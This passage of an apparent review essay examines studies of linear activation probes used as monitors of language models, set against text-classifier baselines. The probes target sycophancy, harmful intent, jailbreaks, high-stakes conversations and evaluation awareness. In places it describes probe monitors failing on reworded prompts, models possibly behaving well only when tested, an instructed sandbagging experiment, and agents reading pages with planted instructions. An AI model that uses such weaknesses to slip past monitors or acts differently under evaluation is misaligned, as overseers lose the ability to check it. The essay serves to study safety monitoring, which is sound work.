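The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the token that ends the reply. The text baseline was a logistic regression on TF-IDF features of the replies.

| Model | Kind of sycophancy | Probe AUROC | TF-IDF AUROC |
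|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The replies show why word counts do so well. One sycophantic reply from Gemma begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", while a non-sycophantic one begins "Okay, I understand you disagree." GPT-5-mini had also cut every reply down to the part that states the model's position, which removed most of the other words.

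Baez and colleagues conclude that surface cues contribute to the probes' scores, but that the activations, particularly Llama's, must also hold some structure that can't be recovered from the text alone. The second claim conflicts with the data-processing inequality. The comparison is also uneven, because the text classifier received only the last reply, while the activations reflect the whole conversation. On Gemma, it is doubtful that the probes outperformed the text classifier at all. Each trial left about 100 conversations for testing, and an AUROC of 0.97 measured on 100 balanced examples has a standard error of nearly 0.02. Averaging over five trials reduces the error somewhat, but a difference of 0.01 could still easily be chance.

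The study's main claim is based on how well probes trained on one kind of sycophancy detect the other. Gemma's factual probe scored 0.91 on opinion sycophancy and its opinion probe scored 0.87 on factual sycophancy, while Llama's scored 0.61 and 0.70. Baez and colleagues infer that Gemma has a largely unified representation of sycophancy and that Llama's representations of the two kinds are more distinct. But they report no transfer scores for TF-IDF. If Gemma uses the same phrases to give in on facts and on opinions while Llama uses different ones, TF-IDF classifiers would show the same pattern of transfer. The printed examples, all from Gemma, fit this explanation. Both sycophantic replies start by telling the user they are right, and both non-sycophantic replies start with the same five words.

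The steering experiments are better evidence, because they measure an effect on behaviour. Adding a sycophancy direction to Gemma's activations changed the rate of sycophantic replies by more than 60 percentage points, whether the direction came from factual or opinion sycophancy. In Llama, the rate of factual sycophancy changed by 22 points with factual directions and 11 with opinion directions, while the rate of opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with opinion directions and 19 with factual directions. These results don't depend on how well a classifier can separate the replies, although a direction that only promotes stock phrases of agreement might also produce them.

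XSTest is much harder for word-count classifiers because both classes contain alarming words. In Tsatsos's comparison, prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.508, single words 0.679, single words with word pairs 0.680, and character runs 0.728. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 and beat the character classifier in all eight test folds for each of the four models. Tsatsos chose the best of the four text classifiers by test score, which slightly favours the text baseline and so makes the probes' gain more credible.

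On the second set of prompts, drawn largely from the benchmark OR-Bench, all the classifiers did worse.

| Model | Gain on XSTest | Probe on OR-Bench | Text on OR-Bench | Gain on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.640 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.640 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.640 | 0.20 |

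For Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are benign, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. Tsatsos concludes that part of what the probes detect is the appearance of harm. A probe can therefore clearly outperform a word-count classifier without tracking harm itself, because whether a prompt sounds dangerous depends on whole sentences, which word counts capture poorly.

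Training data also matters. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, mainly study how to move probes from one model to another, but they also trained TF-IDF classifiers on different numbers of labelled texts. The last row shows the probes they trained on Qwen2.5-7B, with labels from the same datasets. Jailbreaking here means prompts that try to get around a model's safety training.

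| Training labels | Toxicity | Sentiment | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, 25 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.842 |
| TF-IDF, 100 | 0.740 | 0.614 | 0.934 |
| TF-IDF, 500 | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.967 |
| TF-IDF, all | 0.904 | 0.845 | 0.982 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-7B | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.974 |

With all the labels, the probe's gain over the text classifier is 0.07 for toxicity, 0.13 for sentiment and slightly below zero for jailbreaking. Against a text classifier trained on 500 labels, the gain for toxicity would have looked twice as large. About 7.5% of the texts in the toxicity dataset are toxic, so 500 labels include about 38 toxic examples, compared with about 383 in the full training set of about 5,000. The additional examples help the text classifier greatly because it can't weigh an insult that is missing from its training data.

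Lee and Kondor attribute the gap in sentiment to combinations of words such as "not bad". For jailbreaking, by contrast, no jailbreaks remained after they removed every test prompt containing any of the 50 words that best predicted a jailbreak.

Their own comparison is between text classifiers and transferred probes. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B, aligned that model's activations with another model's using unlabelled texts, and applied the probe to the second model. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.952, which they compared with 0.836 for TF-IDF with 500 labels, noting that the probe needed no labels for the new model. But the original probe had needed labels, and a text classifier trained on those same labels works for every model without transfer, since the texts don't change. That classifier is the fair baseline. Its AUROC for toxicity is 0.904, still below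 the transferred probe's 0.952. For jailbreaking, its AUROC is 0.982, higher than the transferred probes' 0.932 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.669 on Mistral-7B.

Lee and Kondor also tested toxicity texts that lacked the 50 most predictive words. On these, TF-IDF fell to 0.751, while the transferred probe scored 0.969. This test puts TF-IDF at a disadvantage because it removes the examples that TF-IDF classifies most easily. A second test set, in which toxic and harmless texts had similar vocabularies, is fairer. TF-IDF scored 0.706 on it and the probe 0.852. The probe's score was also lower than on the original test set, but it fell only about half as much as TF-IDF's. On the corresponding jailbreaking set, TF-IDF stayed ahead, with 0.828 against 0.778.

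### Sentence embeddings

A sentence-embedding model turns a text into a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors even if they share few words. A logistic regression on these vectors is the natural next baseline.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used a text baseline in a study of assistants that can call external tools. Before choosing a tool, an assistant has to work out what a request calls for. The researchers describe this with three yes-or-no labels: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. Together, the labels define eight classes. The researchers trained probes on the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, taken at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

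All the text baselines were trained on the same 1,600 requests as the probes. They were a TF-IDF classifier on words and word pairs, a version that added runs of characters, and a logistic regression on E5-large-v2 embeddings. One test set had 920 ordinary requests, and another had 220 with misleading wording. In one of the misleading requests, the user mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the assistant must look up live data, but the answer is in the request.

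| Classifier | All three labels correct, ordinary requests | All three labels correct, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Words and character runs | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| E5 embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Probe, Qwen 3 8B | 92.50% | 62.27% |
| Probe, Gemma 2 9B | 94.78% | 60.91% |
| Probe, Mistral 7B | 92.50% | 58.18% |

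Llama's probe beat the best text baseline by 8 points on the ordinary requests, where guessing would give 12.5%, and by 22 points on the misleading ones. Choo and colleagues conclude that the probes capture capability information beyond the patterns these baselines use, which is a suitably narrow claim. They acknowledge that the misleading wording lowered the probes' scores too, by more than 30 points in most of the models.

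Llama's probe beat word counts on both labels. On the misleading requests aimed at the calculation label, word counts were right 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing because the wording was chosen to suggest the wrong answer. The embeddings reached 56% and the probe 67%. On requests aimed at the world-changing label, word counts reached 79% and the probe 97%. Word counts do fairly well there because the labelling rule depends on the words used. A request to "find a hotel" counts as a harmless search, even if the user clearly means to book a room later, and any explicit action verb such as "book" decides the label.

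The embeddings did no better than word counts overall, so a more sophisticated baseline isn't necessarily stronger. E5 produces general-purpose vectors, and the study trained only the logistic regression on top of them. A language model fine-tuned on the 1,600 requests would have been a harder test. It could learn to detect that the number of cables is already given and might close much of the gap on the misleading requests.

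Choo and colleagues also asked each of the four language models to classify the 920 ordinary requests in words, but gave it only the definitions and four labelled requests to learn from. The models got all three labels right for 54% to 69% of the requests. The study's title refers to this gap between what a probe can decode and what the model writes when asked.

But word counts also did much better than the models' written answers. For Llama, the probe beat the written answers by 26 points, and a classifier on words and characters, with no access to the model, beat them by 18. The obvious explanation for those 18 points is that the classifier learned the labelling conventions from 1,600 examples and the prompted model from four. Choo and colleagues note that probing and prompting have different forms of access and that other prompts might narrow the gap between them.

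A fair comparison also requires tuning the probe and the text baseline with equal care. Researchers routinely search dozens of layers for the best probe but leave the text baseline at its default settings. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) avoids this by choosing the settings of its TF-IDF and embedding classifiers with the same cross-validation rule it uses for the probe. How the probe is trained matters just as much. In one of the paper's tests, the difference between the average activations of the two classes gave a direction that scored 0.741, while a direction fitted by logistic regression scored 0.806. This 0.065 difference between two linear classifiers on activations is larger than three of the four gains over text in the sycophancy study.

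### Language models as text classifiers

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with the strongest kind of text baseline. The task was to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

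GPT-4o wrote the training examples. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes texts, it relied too much on particular words to signal the difference. So they had it invent situations first and then write texts for them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also used a text baseline, a bag-of-words classifier, to clean the training data, removing examples in which a word such as "minor" or "trivial" dominated the prediction. This makes it harder for a probe to learn to rely on those words, but it doesn't prevent subtler shortcuts.

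The test data came from six existing datasets, including medical notes, conversations with tool calls and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and McKenzie and colleagues kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples.

The researchers used two types of language-model baseline, with Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned baselines were trained on the same synthetic examples as the probes, with all weights trainable. The prompted baselines received no training examples, only an instruction to judge the stakes, and each one's score was the relative probability of the two possible verdicts. To make the prompted baselines as strong as possible, the researchers tried four instructions on development data and kept the best for each model.

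The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. They scored higher than all the 1B models, the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, and the prompted versions of Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, but lower than the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the prompted Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Whether a probe's gain over text is positive or negative therefore depends on which language model it is compared with. A researcher who had tested only 1B models would have reported that the probes clearly outperformed text classifiers.

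The result for Llama-3.3-70B is especially relevant because the probes were trained on that model's activations. When asked a question about a conversation it had read, the model identified high stakes better than a probe on its own activations did. These scores give no evidence that the activations contain information about the conversation that the text doesn't.

The ranking isn't entirely stable. The performance of fine-tuned models varied considerably with the random seed, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that Gemma-3-12B did worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B because it was poorly tuned. The probes beat every baseline except Llama-3.3-70B on a dataset of provocative prompts, but they did worse than nearly all the baselines on one about mental health, and the researchers say they don't know why.

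Adding examples from the test domains to the training data improved the probes considerably. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This is useful for anyone adapting a monitor, but it doesn't show that probes beat text baselines under equal conditions, because the study didn't train the prompted model or the fine-tuned models on those examples.

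The probe beat several language models on average, but some of its mistakes resemble those of a keyword filter. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, then as low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

### Monitoring and interpretation

A probe that only matches a text classifier's performance fails to show what the model represents, but it may still be useful to an operator who wants to catch dangerous conversations. The operator cares about how many cases the monitor catches, how many false alarms it raises, and what it costs to run, so they don't have to know whether the probe responds to a concept of high stakes or to some mixture of words and topics.

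On cost, the probe's advantage is enormous. McKenzie and colleagues estimated the arithmetic operations each method needs per token. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, their figures give:

| Method | Operations per conversation | Relative to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 16 million | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 trillion | 120,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 trillion | 980,000 |
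| Llama-3.3-70B | 140 trillion | 8.5 million |

The figures are for a setting where Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user, so getting its activations takes no extra computation. A text classifier based on a language model has to process the conversation again. Running the probe on a million conversations takes about as much computation as running Llama-3.1-8B on one.

Suppose that 10,000 of those million conversations are high-stakes. With thresholds that allow false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones, the best probe in the study caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. At those rates, the probe would correctly detect 4,300 conversations in this hypothetical traffic and the language model 5,500, with 9,900 false alarms each. The probe would use roughly 4 billion operations per correct detection. The language model would use about 3,000 trillion, even if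 it needed only as much compute as Llama-3.1-8B. An operator without enough compute to run a language model on every conversation is no worse off using the probe, because the alternative is to check only a small sample.

The calculation also shows why McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend either method as the only safeguard where false alarms directly affect users. More than two thirds of the probe's alarms would be false. They propose using the probe as a first filter and passing the conversations it flags to a language model, so that a false alarm uses extra computation instead of annoying a user. The probe can then be set to flag 20% to 40% of harmless conversations, and at that setting it catches far more of the high-stakes ones. At 20%, the language model would read only about a fifth of this traffic.

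In these experiments, the probe scored every conversation, and a language model then scored those closest to the probe's median score. The final score for those conversations was the average of the probe's score and the language model's. With the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, passing on 40% of the conversations gave the same performance as running that model on all of them. Even the fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which did worse than the probe on its own, improved the results when combined with it. Combining the probe with the strongest baseline, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did not raise peak performance above the baseline's, but came close to it with much less compute.

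Selecting conversations from real traffic would probably require a different method. Looking near the median score is a sensible way to find doubtful cases when half the conversations are high-stakes, as in the test data. When only 1% are high-stakes, conversations near the median are almost certainly harmless, and the doubtful cases have scores near the top.

McKenzie and colleagues take the improvement from combining probes with language models as a sign that the two have complementary information. The improvement does suggest that they make different errors, but two text classifiers with different training can also make different errors, and averaging them often helps for the same reason. This hardly matters for monitoring, but it matters for claims about internal states, because an improved combination isn't evidence of information that the text lacks.

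The case for using probes as low-compute monitors depends on which text classifier the probe ties with. A probe that ties with an 8B model uses nearly a million times less compute, but one that ties with word counts saves practically none, and counting words doesn't require access to the model's activations. On Lee and Kondor's jailbreaking data, where TF-IDF trained on all the labels slightly beat the probe, an operator would have little reason to prefer the probe.

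A probe might still be worth using if it held up better than a text classifier on new data. The toxicity results with matched vocabulary suggest that it does, as do Tsatsos's results for the largest model. But probes also have trouble with new data. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An operator who relied on the XSTest figure would miss most of the harmful requests without knowing it. For monitoring, a text baseline is therefore most useful on data that resemble the traffic to be monitored, where it shows whether the probe is worth the extra engineering.

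Some more ambitious monitors are meant to catch a model that writes harmless-looking text while pursuing a different aim. McKenzie and colleagues name scheming as a possible target for future probes, and they leave open whether any safety-critical states can be detected only from a model's activations. If such a probe only matched a good text classifier, there would be no evidence that it could detect what the text conceals. McKenzie and colleagues' data couldn't have shown whether a probe can do this, because GPT-4o assigned every label by reading the conversation, and everything the probe had to detect was therefore visible in the text.

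## Rewriting the text to see what the probe follows

When a probe scores the same as a text classifier, changing the text can show whether the two use the same cues. In most datasets of harmful requests, the harmful and harmless prompts differ in phrasing and layout as well as in meaning. A researcher can take a harmful prompt, change either its phrasing or its harmfulness while keeping the other, and run the trained probe on the result. A probe that relies on phrasing will flag harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones and miss harmful prompts phrased differently.

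A test like this examines one trained probe. The activations may contain better information that the probe didn't learn to use, because its training data could be classified without it.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) tested probes meant to detect malicious prompts on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were support vector machines, another simple type of classifier, and used the last layer's activations at the last token. Each training set combined one source of malicious prompts, such as the benchmark AdvBench, with one harmless source, such as Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The probes were always more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sources.

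The text baseline was naive Bayes, which counts how often each word or short run of words occurs in each class and combines the resulting odds. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most pairs of datasets. Wang and colleagues call this comparable to the probes' accuracy, which is fair for most pairs. But at the low end of the range, the probe was ahead by about 14 points, so the scores alone can't show that the probe used only words.

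The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o also paraphrased some of these rewritten prompts to remove the phrasing typical of the malicious datasets. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with Alpaca as the harmless training source.

| Malicious source | Accuracy on original prompts | Accuracy after the harm was replaced | Accuracy after paraphrasing as well |
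|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100.0% | 17.0% | not tested |
| JailbreakBench | 98.6% | 9.0% | not tested |

Across the three models in this experiment, the probes still classified 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious, so their accuracy was between 8% and 37%. Wang and colleagues describe this as a collapse in performance, but the probes' outputs changed much less than their accuracy did, because the correct answer had changed from "malicious" to "harmless". When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified at most 17% of the prompts as malicious.

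These results cover three of the four combinations of phrasing and content, leaving out harmful requests in unfamiliar phrasing. Another of the team's experiments comes close to testing that case. They trained probes on Alpaca and a malicious source called ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on other datasets. On Llama-3.1-70B, the probe correctly classified 94.6% of the harmless prompts in Dolly as harmless, but it recognised only 0.4% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 0.5% in HarmBench. With a different malicious training source, BeaverTailsEval, the probes did better, but none recognised more than 43.4% of the prompts in either benchmark. The near-zero scores probably arose because ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had only learned to flag questions would make about the same errors.

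The rewriting has a weakness. GPT-4o was instructed to replace harmful words with harmless ones that sound or look similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A language model may well read "lauder clothes" as a misspelled reference to laundering, in which case the probe would be responding partly to meaning when it flags the text. Ordinary substitutes such as "wash clothes" would have avoided this problem.

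Wang and colleagues also don't report naive Bayes scores for the rewritten prompts, though the classifier was already trained and would have taken seconds to run. If naive Bayes also flagged most of the harmless versions, that would suggest both classifiers respond to the same leftover phrases. If it classified them as harmless, the probe must be responding to something that word counts miss, such as sentence structure or the resemblance between "lauder" and "launder".

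### Accuracy depends on the threshold

Accuracy can exaggerate how badly a probe fails on new prompts. Suppose a probe gives the original malicious prompts a score of 5, their harmless versions 2 and Alpaca's prompts −5. With the threshold at 0, it classifies every harmless version as malicious, so its accuracy on them is 0%. But it ranks every malicious prompt above its harmless version, so the AUROC between the two groups is 1, and a threshold of 3 would classify everything correctly. The probe in this example responds strongly to harm, but its threshold is wrong because the training data contained nothing between AdvBench and Alpaca.

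The results on new datasets are similarly ambiguous. On Llama-3.1-70B, 94.6% of Dolly's harmless prompts and 99.6% of AdvBench's malicious ones fell below the threshold. These figures are compatible with any AUROC between almost 0 and about 0.95. The AUROC would reach about 0.95 if, among the prompts below the threshold, every malicious one scored higher than every harmless one. An AUROC comparing malicious prompts with their harmless versions would show how much the probe responds to the harm itself, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracies.

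Their visual argument is a plot of the activations made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The malicious prompts overlapped with their harmless versions in the plot, which suggests that harm isn't among the largest differences between prompts. Harm could still lie along a direction in which the activations vary less, and a probe can find such a direction if it is needed to separate the training labels.

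An operator has to use some threshold, and a probe that flags four out of five harmless requests is useless whatever its AUROC. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) asks whether probes can separate harmful requests from harmless ones of similar form at a useful threshold. How well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones matters more for determining what the activations represent.

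### The probe's training data

Wang and colleagues also ran their probes on the safe prompts of XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process, and got false alarms on 40% to 80% of them. The probes therefore respond to alarming words as well as phrasing. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in probes that monitor conversations in real time, which often flag harmless professional prompts for containing sensitive biological terms.

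Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts about as badly as the support vector machine. But all three classifiers were trained on the same data, in which phrasing alone was almost enough to identify the malicious prompts, so the similar failures could come from the data. Tsatsos's probes, trained on XSTest itself, separated its safe and unsafe prompts well, so the activations of comparable models contain more information than Wang and colleagues' probes used.

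The team's results for different layers also point to the training data. A probe on the first layer reached 94% to 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the training sources, so the task required almost none of the model's processing. On AdvBench prompts, which were outside the training data, middle-layer probes recognised 32% to 46% of the malicious requests and first-layer probes 23% to 33%. The later layers may hold somewhat more useful information, but training does little to make a probe use it when the first layer's activations are enough for 94% accuracy.

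When the researchers asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly in each of four datasets. Nobody had given the models labelled examples from these datasets, so they couldn't have learned which source went with which label. This is good evidence that the models can recognise harmful requests and that the probes didn't use this ability. The evidence would be stronger if the models had also judged the rewritten prompts, because harmful requests in these four datasets also look harmful.

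Researchers can also encipher a text, which changes its surface completely but keeps its meaning. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports that probes trained on ordinary models still worked on versions fine-tuned with character-level ciphers, with an AUROC of up to 0.99. A word-count classifier trained on ordinary text would fail on enciphered text because it would recognise none of the words. The probes' success therefore shows that the activations reflect the text behind the cipher. But the probes may still be detecting alarming words rather than harmful intent, because a model that has learned the cipher may reconstruct the words internally, and a probe that detects only keywords would then work as before.

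### Removing the telling words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested probes meant to detect malicious intent in language-model agents. When the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models. The researchers conclude that the probes rely on surface cues rather than an understanding of intent.

An AUROC below 0.10 means that the activations of the shortened prompts still separate the two classes well along the probe's direction, but in the wrong order. A probe with no information about the label would score 0.5. At 0.10, the probe ranks the harmless prompt above the malicious one in 90% of pairs, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.90.

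To see how a ranking can reverse, suppose that a probe adds 3 points for each alarming word and subtracts 1 for each technical word, and that malicious prompts contain more of both.

| Prompt | Alarming words | Technical words | Score | Score without alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The malicious prompt ranks higher when all the words are present, so the AUROC is 1. Once the alarming words are deleted, only the technical ones affect the score, and the AUROC falls to 0, even though the probe's rule hasn't changed and the remaining words still distinguish the prompts perfectly. Deletion can also cause a reversal by breaking up sentences. If the deleted words come mostly from malicious prompts, those prompts become fragments, which the probe may score lower than intact harmless sentences.

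A deeper problem for the conclusion about intent is that deleting words can remove the intent itself. Removing "bomb" from "How can I make a bomb?" leaves "How can I make a?", which expresses no harmful intent but is still labeled "malicious". Even a perfect detector of intent would fail on such a prompt. The drop from 1.0 shows that the probe relied on the deleted words, but a reader would often need them too. If the deletions remove the intent, a detector of intent should drop to 0.5. The further fall to below 0.10 suggests that something else in the shortened prompts affects the score.

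Testing only on complete texts that never contained the telling words avoids this problem, because their meaning is intact. Lee and Kondor's transferred probe did well on toxic comments selected in this way. Their task was different, so the result doesn't contradict the workshop paper. But it shows that a probe's dependence on words can look much smaller when the test texts are natural. Training a new probe on the shortened prompts would show how much a linear classifier can still extract from their activations.

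The workshop paper includes a more suitable test, in which malicious and harmless prompts use the same vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes also had weaknesses on this test. The paper proposes contrastive intent probing, which trains the probe on paired prompts to keep it from relying on shortcuts. In a pilot, this made the probe substantially more robust on pairs with the same vocabulary.

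### Does the model recognise a test?

The dispute over whether probes follow phrasing or meaning matters most for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If models recognise safety tests, they may behave well only during them. Asking a model whether it is being tested gives it a hint, so researchers have looked for the distinction in its activations.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their preferred probe from pairs of very short dialogues. In one pair, the user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the model answers "(A)" for yes in one version and "(B)" for no in the other. At each of the model's 80 layers, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, which gave a direction for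 that layer. To score a new prompt, they projected its tokens' activations onto this direction and averaged the results.

They tested the probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, or SAD, which contains prompts typical of either testing or deployment.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, layer 23 | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction, same layer | 0.517 |

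Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and wasn't simply exploiting spurious correlations. The probe's training data partly support this. It never saw labelled benchmark questions, so it couldn't have learned from labels what benchmarks look like. A word-count classifier trained on the same pairs would have learned nothing useful, because the texts in each pair differ only in the answer letter, and the two letters were balanced across classes.

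The baselines are weak, however, because each reduces a prompt to one number, for its length or its special characters, and a prompt can resemble a benchmark question in many other ways. A classifier trained on how often each word appears in some of the SAD prompts, and tested on the rest, would have shown how well wording alone identifies the test prompts. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe reacted to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

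The researchers also chose the layer by its score on the same SAD prompts, so 0.816 is the best of 80 results, whereas they scored the random directions at only one layer. A later paper, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), shows how much this can matter. It used the same probing method on dozens of smaller models. The best layer in each model scored between 0.60 and 0.86 on SAD prompts, but the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.66, and below 0.5 in a third of the models. In many layers, then, the direction ranked test prompts below deployment prompts. The best of many such layers can have a fairly high score even if the direction has no stable connection with testing.

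Nguyen and colleagues instructed a model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe directions to the model's activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence added to the prompt to make the model believe it was in deployment recovered 83%. Text about the model's situation could therefore change its performance, but steering with the probe directions had little effect.

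### User prompts in the form of benchmark questions

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines a common way of training these probes, which contrasts benchmark questions with real user prompts. Benchmark questions differ from user prompts in format as well as purpose, so Devbunova built a dataset that varies the two separately.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
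| Benchmark format | questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | opening lines from MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT prompts |

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are collections of exam-style questions, ShareGPT contains real conversations with a chatbot, and MuTual is a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the user prompts as multiple-choice or structured word problems. The benchmark questions were originally about twice as long as the user prompts, so Devbunova selected 1,076 user prompts with a similar distribution of lengths.

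She trained two logistic regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts, and the other on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | User prompts | Reformatted user prompts |
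|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified almost all reformatted user prompts as evaluation, and the results were nearly the same from layer 8 to layer 31. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user prompts in an academic tone without changing their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so formal language wasn't the cue. Devbunova concludes that such probes detect benchmark structure and don't isolate evaluation context.

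An error in the rewriting initially masked part of the effect of format. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in the answers in some of the reformatted prompts, which made them look less like benchmark questions. When Devbunova removed these answers, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the standard probe wrongly classified as evaluation rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

Whether the 94.5% are errors depends on the labels. Devbunova labelled each prompt by its origin, so a user's question remains "deployment" even after DeepSeek-V3 has turned it into a multiple-choice problem with four options. A person who saw only the rewritten prompt would probably guess that it came from a test. A model that recognises tests very well would reach the same judgement, and a probe that read this judgement from its activations would classify the prompt as a test. The rewriting changed both the format and the evidence about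 whether the prompt belongs to a test.

Nayan and colleagues' results fit this reading. They asked 32 models directly whether prompts from Devbunova's dataset came from an evaluation, and the best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts. It recognised more than 90% of the benchmark questions as evaluation but almost none of the reformatted user prompts as deployment. Its answers therefore follow the same pattern as the standard probe. Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on format, which is plausible, but these prompts contain little else to judge by.

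*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* studies an agent that reads web pages where an attacker may have planted instructions. A linear probe predicted the attack label with an AUROC of 0.998, but that label recorded only whether the page had an overlay where text could be planted, and a baseline using four metadata numbers did about as well. Testing whether the probe responds to malicious instructions would require pages where the same overlay contains a harmless message.

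### What did the retrained probe learn?

Devbunova writes that the probe trained on all four groups "successfully learns the underlying concept" of evaluation. It certainly stopped relying on format alone. But each group has a distinctive source, and the source determines the label. The probe could get almost every prompt right by learning to tell original benchmark questions from DeepSeek-V3's imitations, and lines of MuTual dialogue from ShareGPT prompts. The 20% of prompts held out for testing came from the same sources as the training prompts, so a probe that recognised the sources would also do well on them.

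The dialogue openings are a strong reason to suspect this. Devbunova used only the first turn of each MuTual dialogue, without the question about it. A reader shouldn't be able to tell from such a line that it belongs to a test, yet the retrained probe classified 100% of them as evaluation. These lines are also shorter than the prompts in the other groups, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the ordinary user prompts.

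The final word of a reformatted prompt may also give away its group. In the examples Nayan and colleagues print, benchmark questions end in "Answer:" or "Solution:". Devbunova removed "Answer:" fields from the reformatted user prompts when she cleaned up the leaked answers. If the groups differ this way throughout the dataset, the final word alone would separate most of the prompts, and the probe uses the activation at the end of the prompt.

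A text classifier trained on the same pooled prompts would have tested this suspicion, but Devbunova reports none, so the probe's gain over text is unknown. If a word-count classifier also got nearly all the prompts right, the figures of 7.2% and 100% would give no reason to believe that the probed model represents evaluation. If it did poorly, the retrained probe's success would be much more interesting, although a stronger text classifier might still recognise DeepSeek-V3's style. A test on new sources would be better still, such as dialogue lines from another benchmark and user prompts reformatted by a different model.

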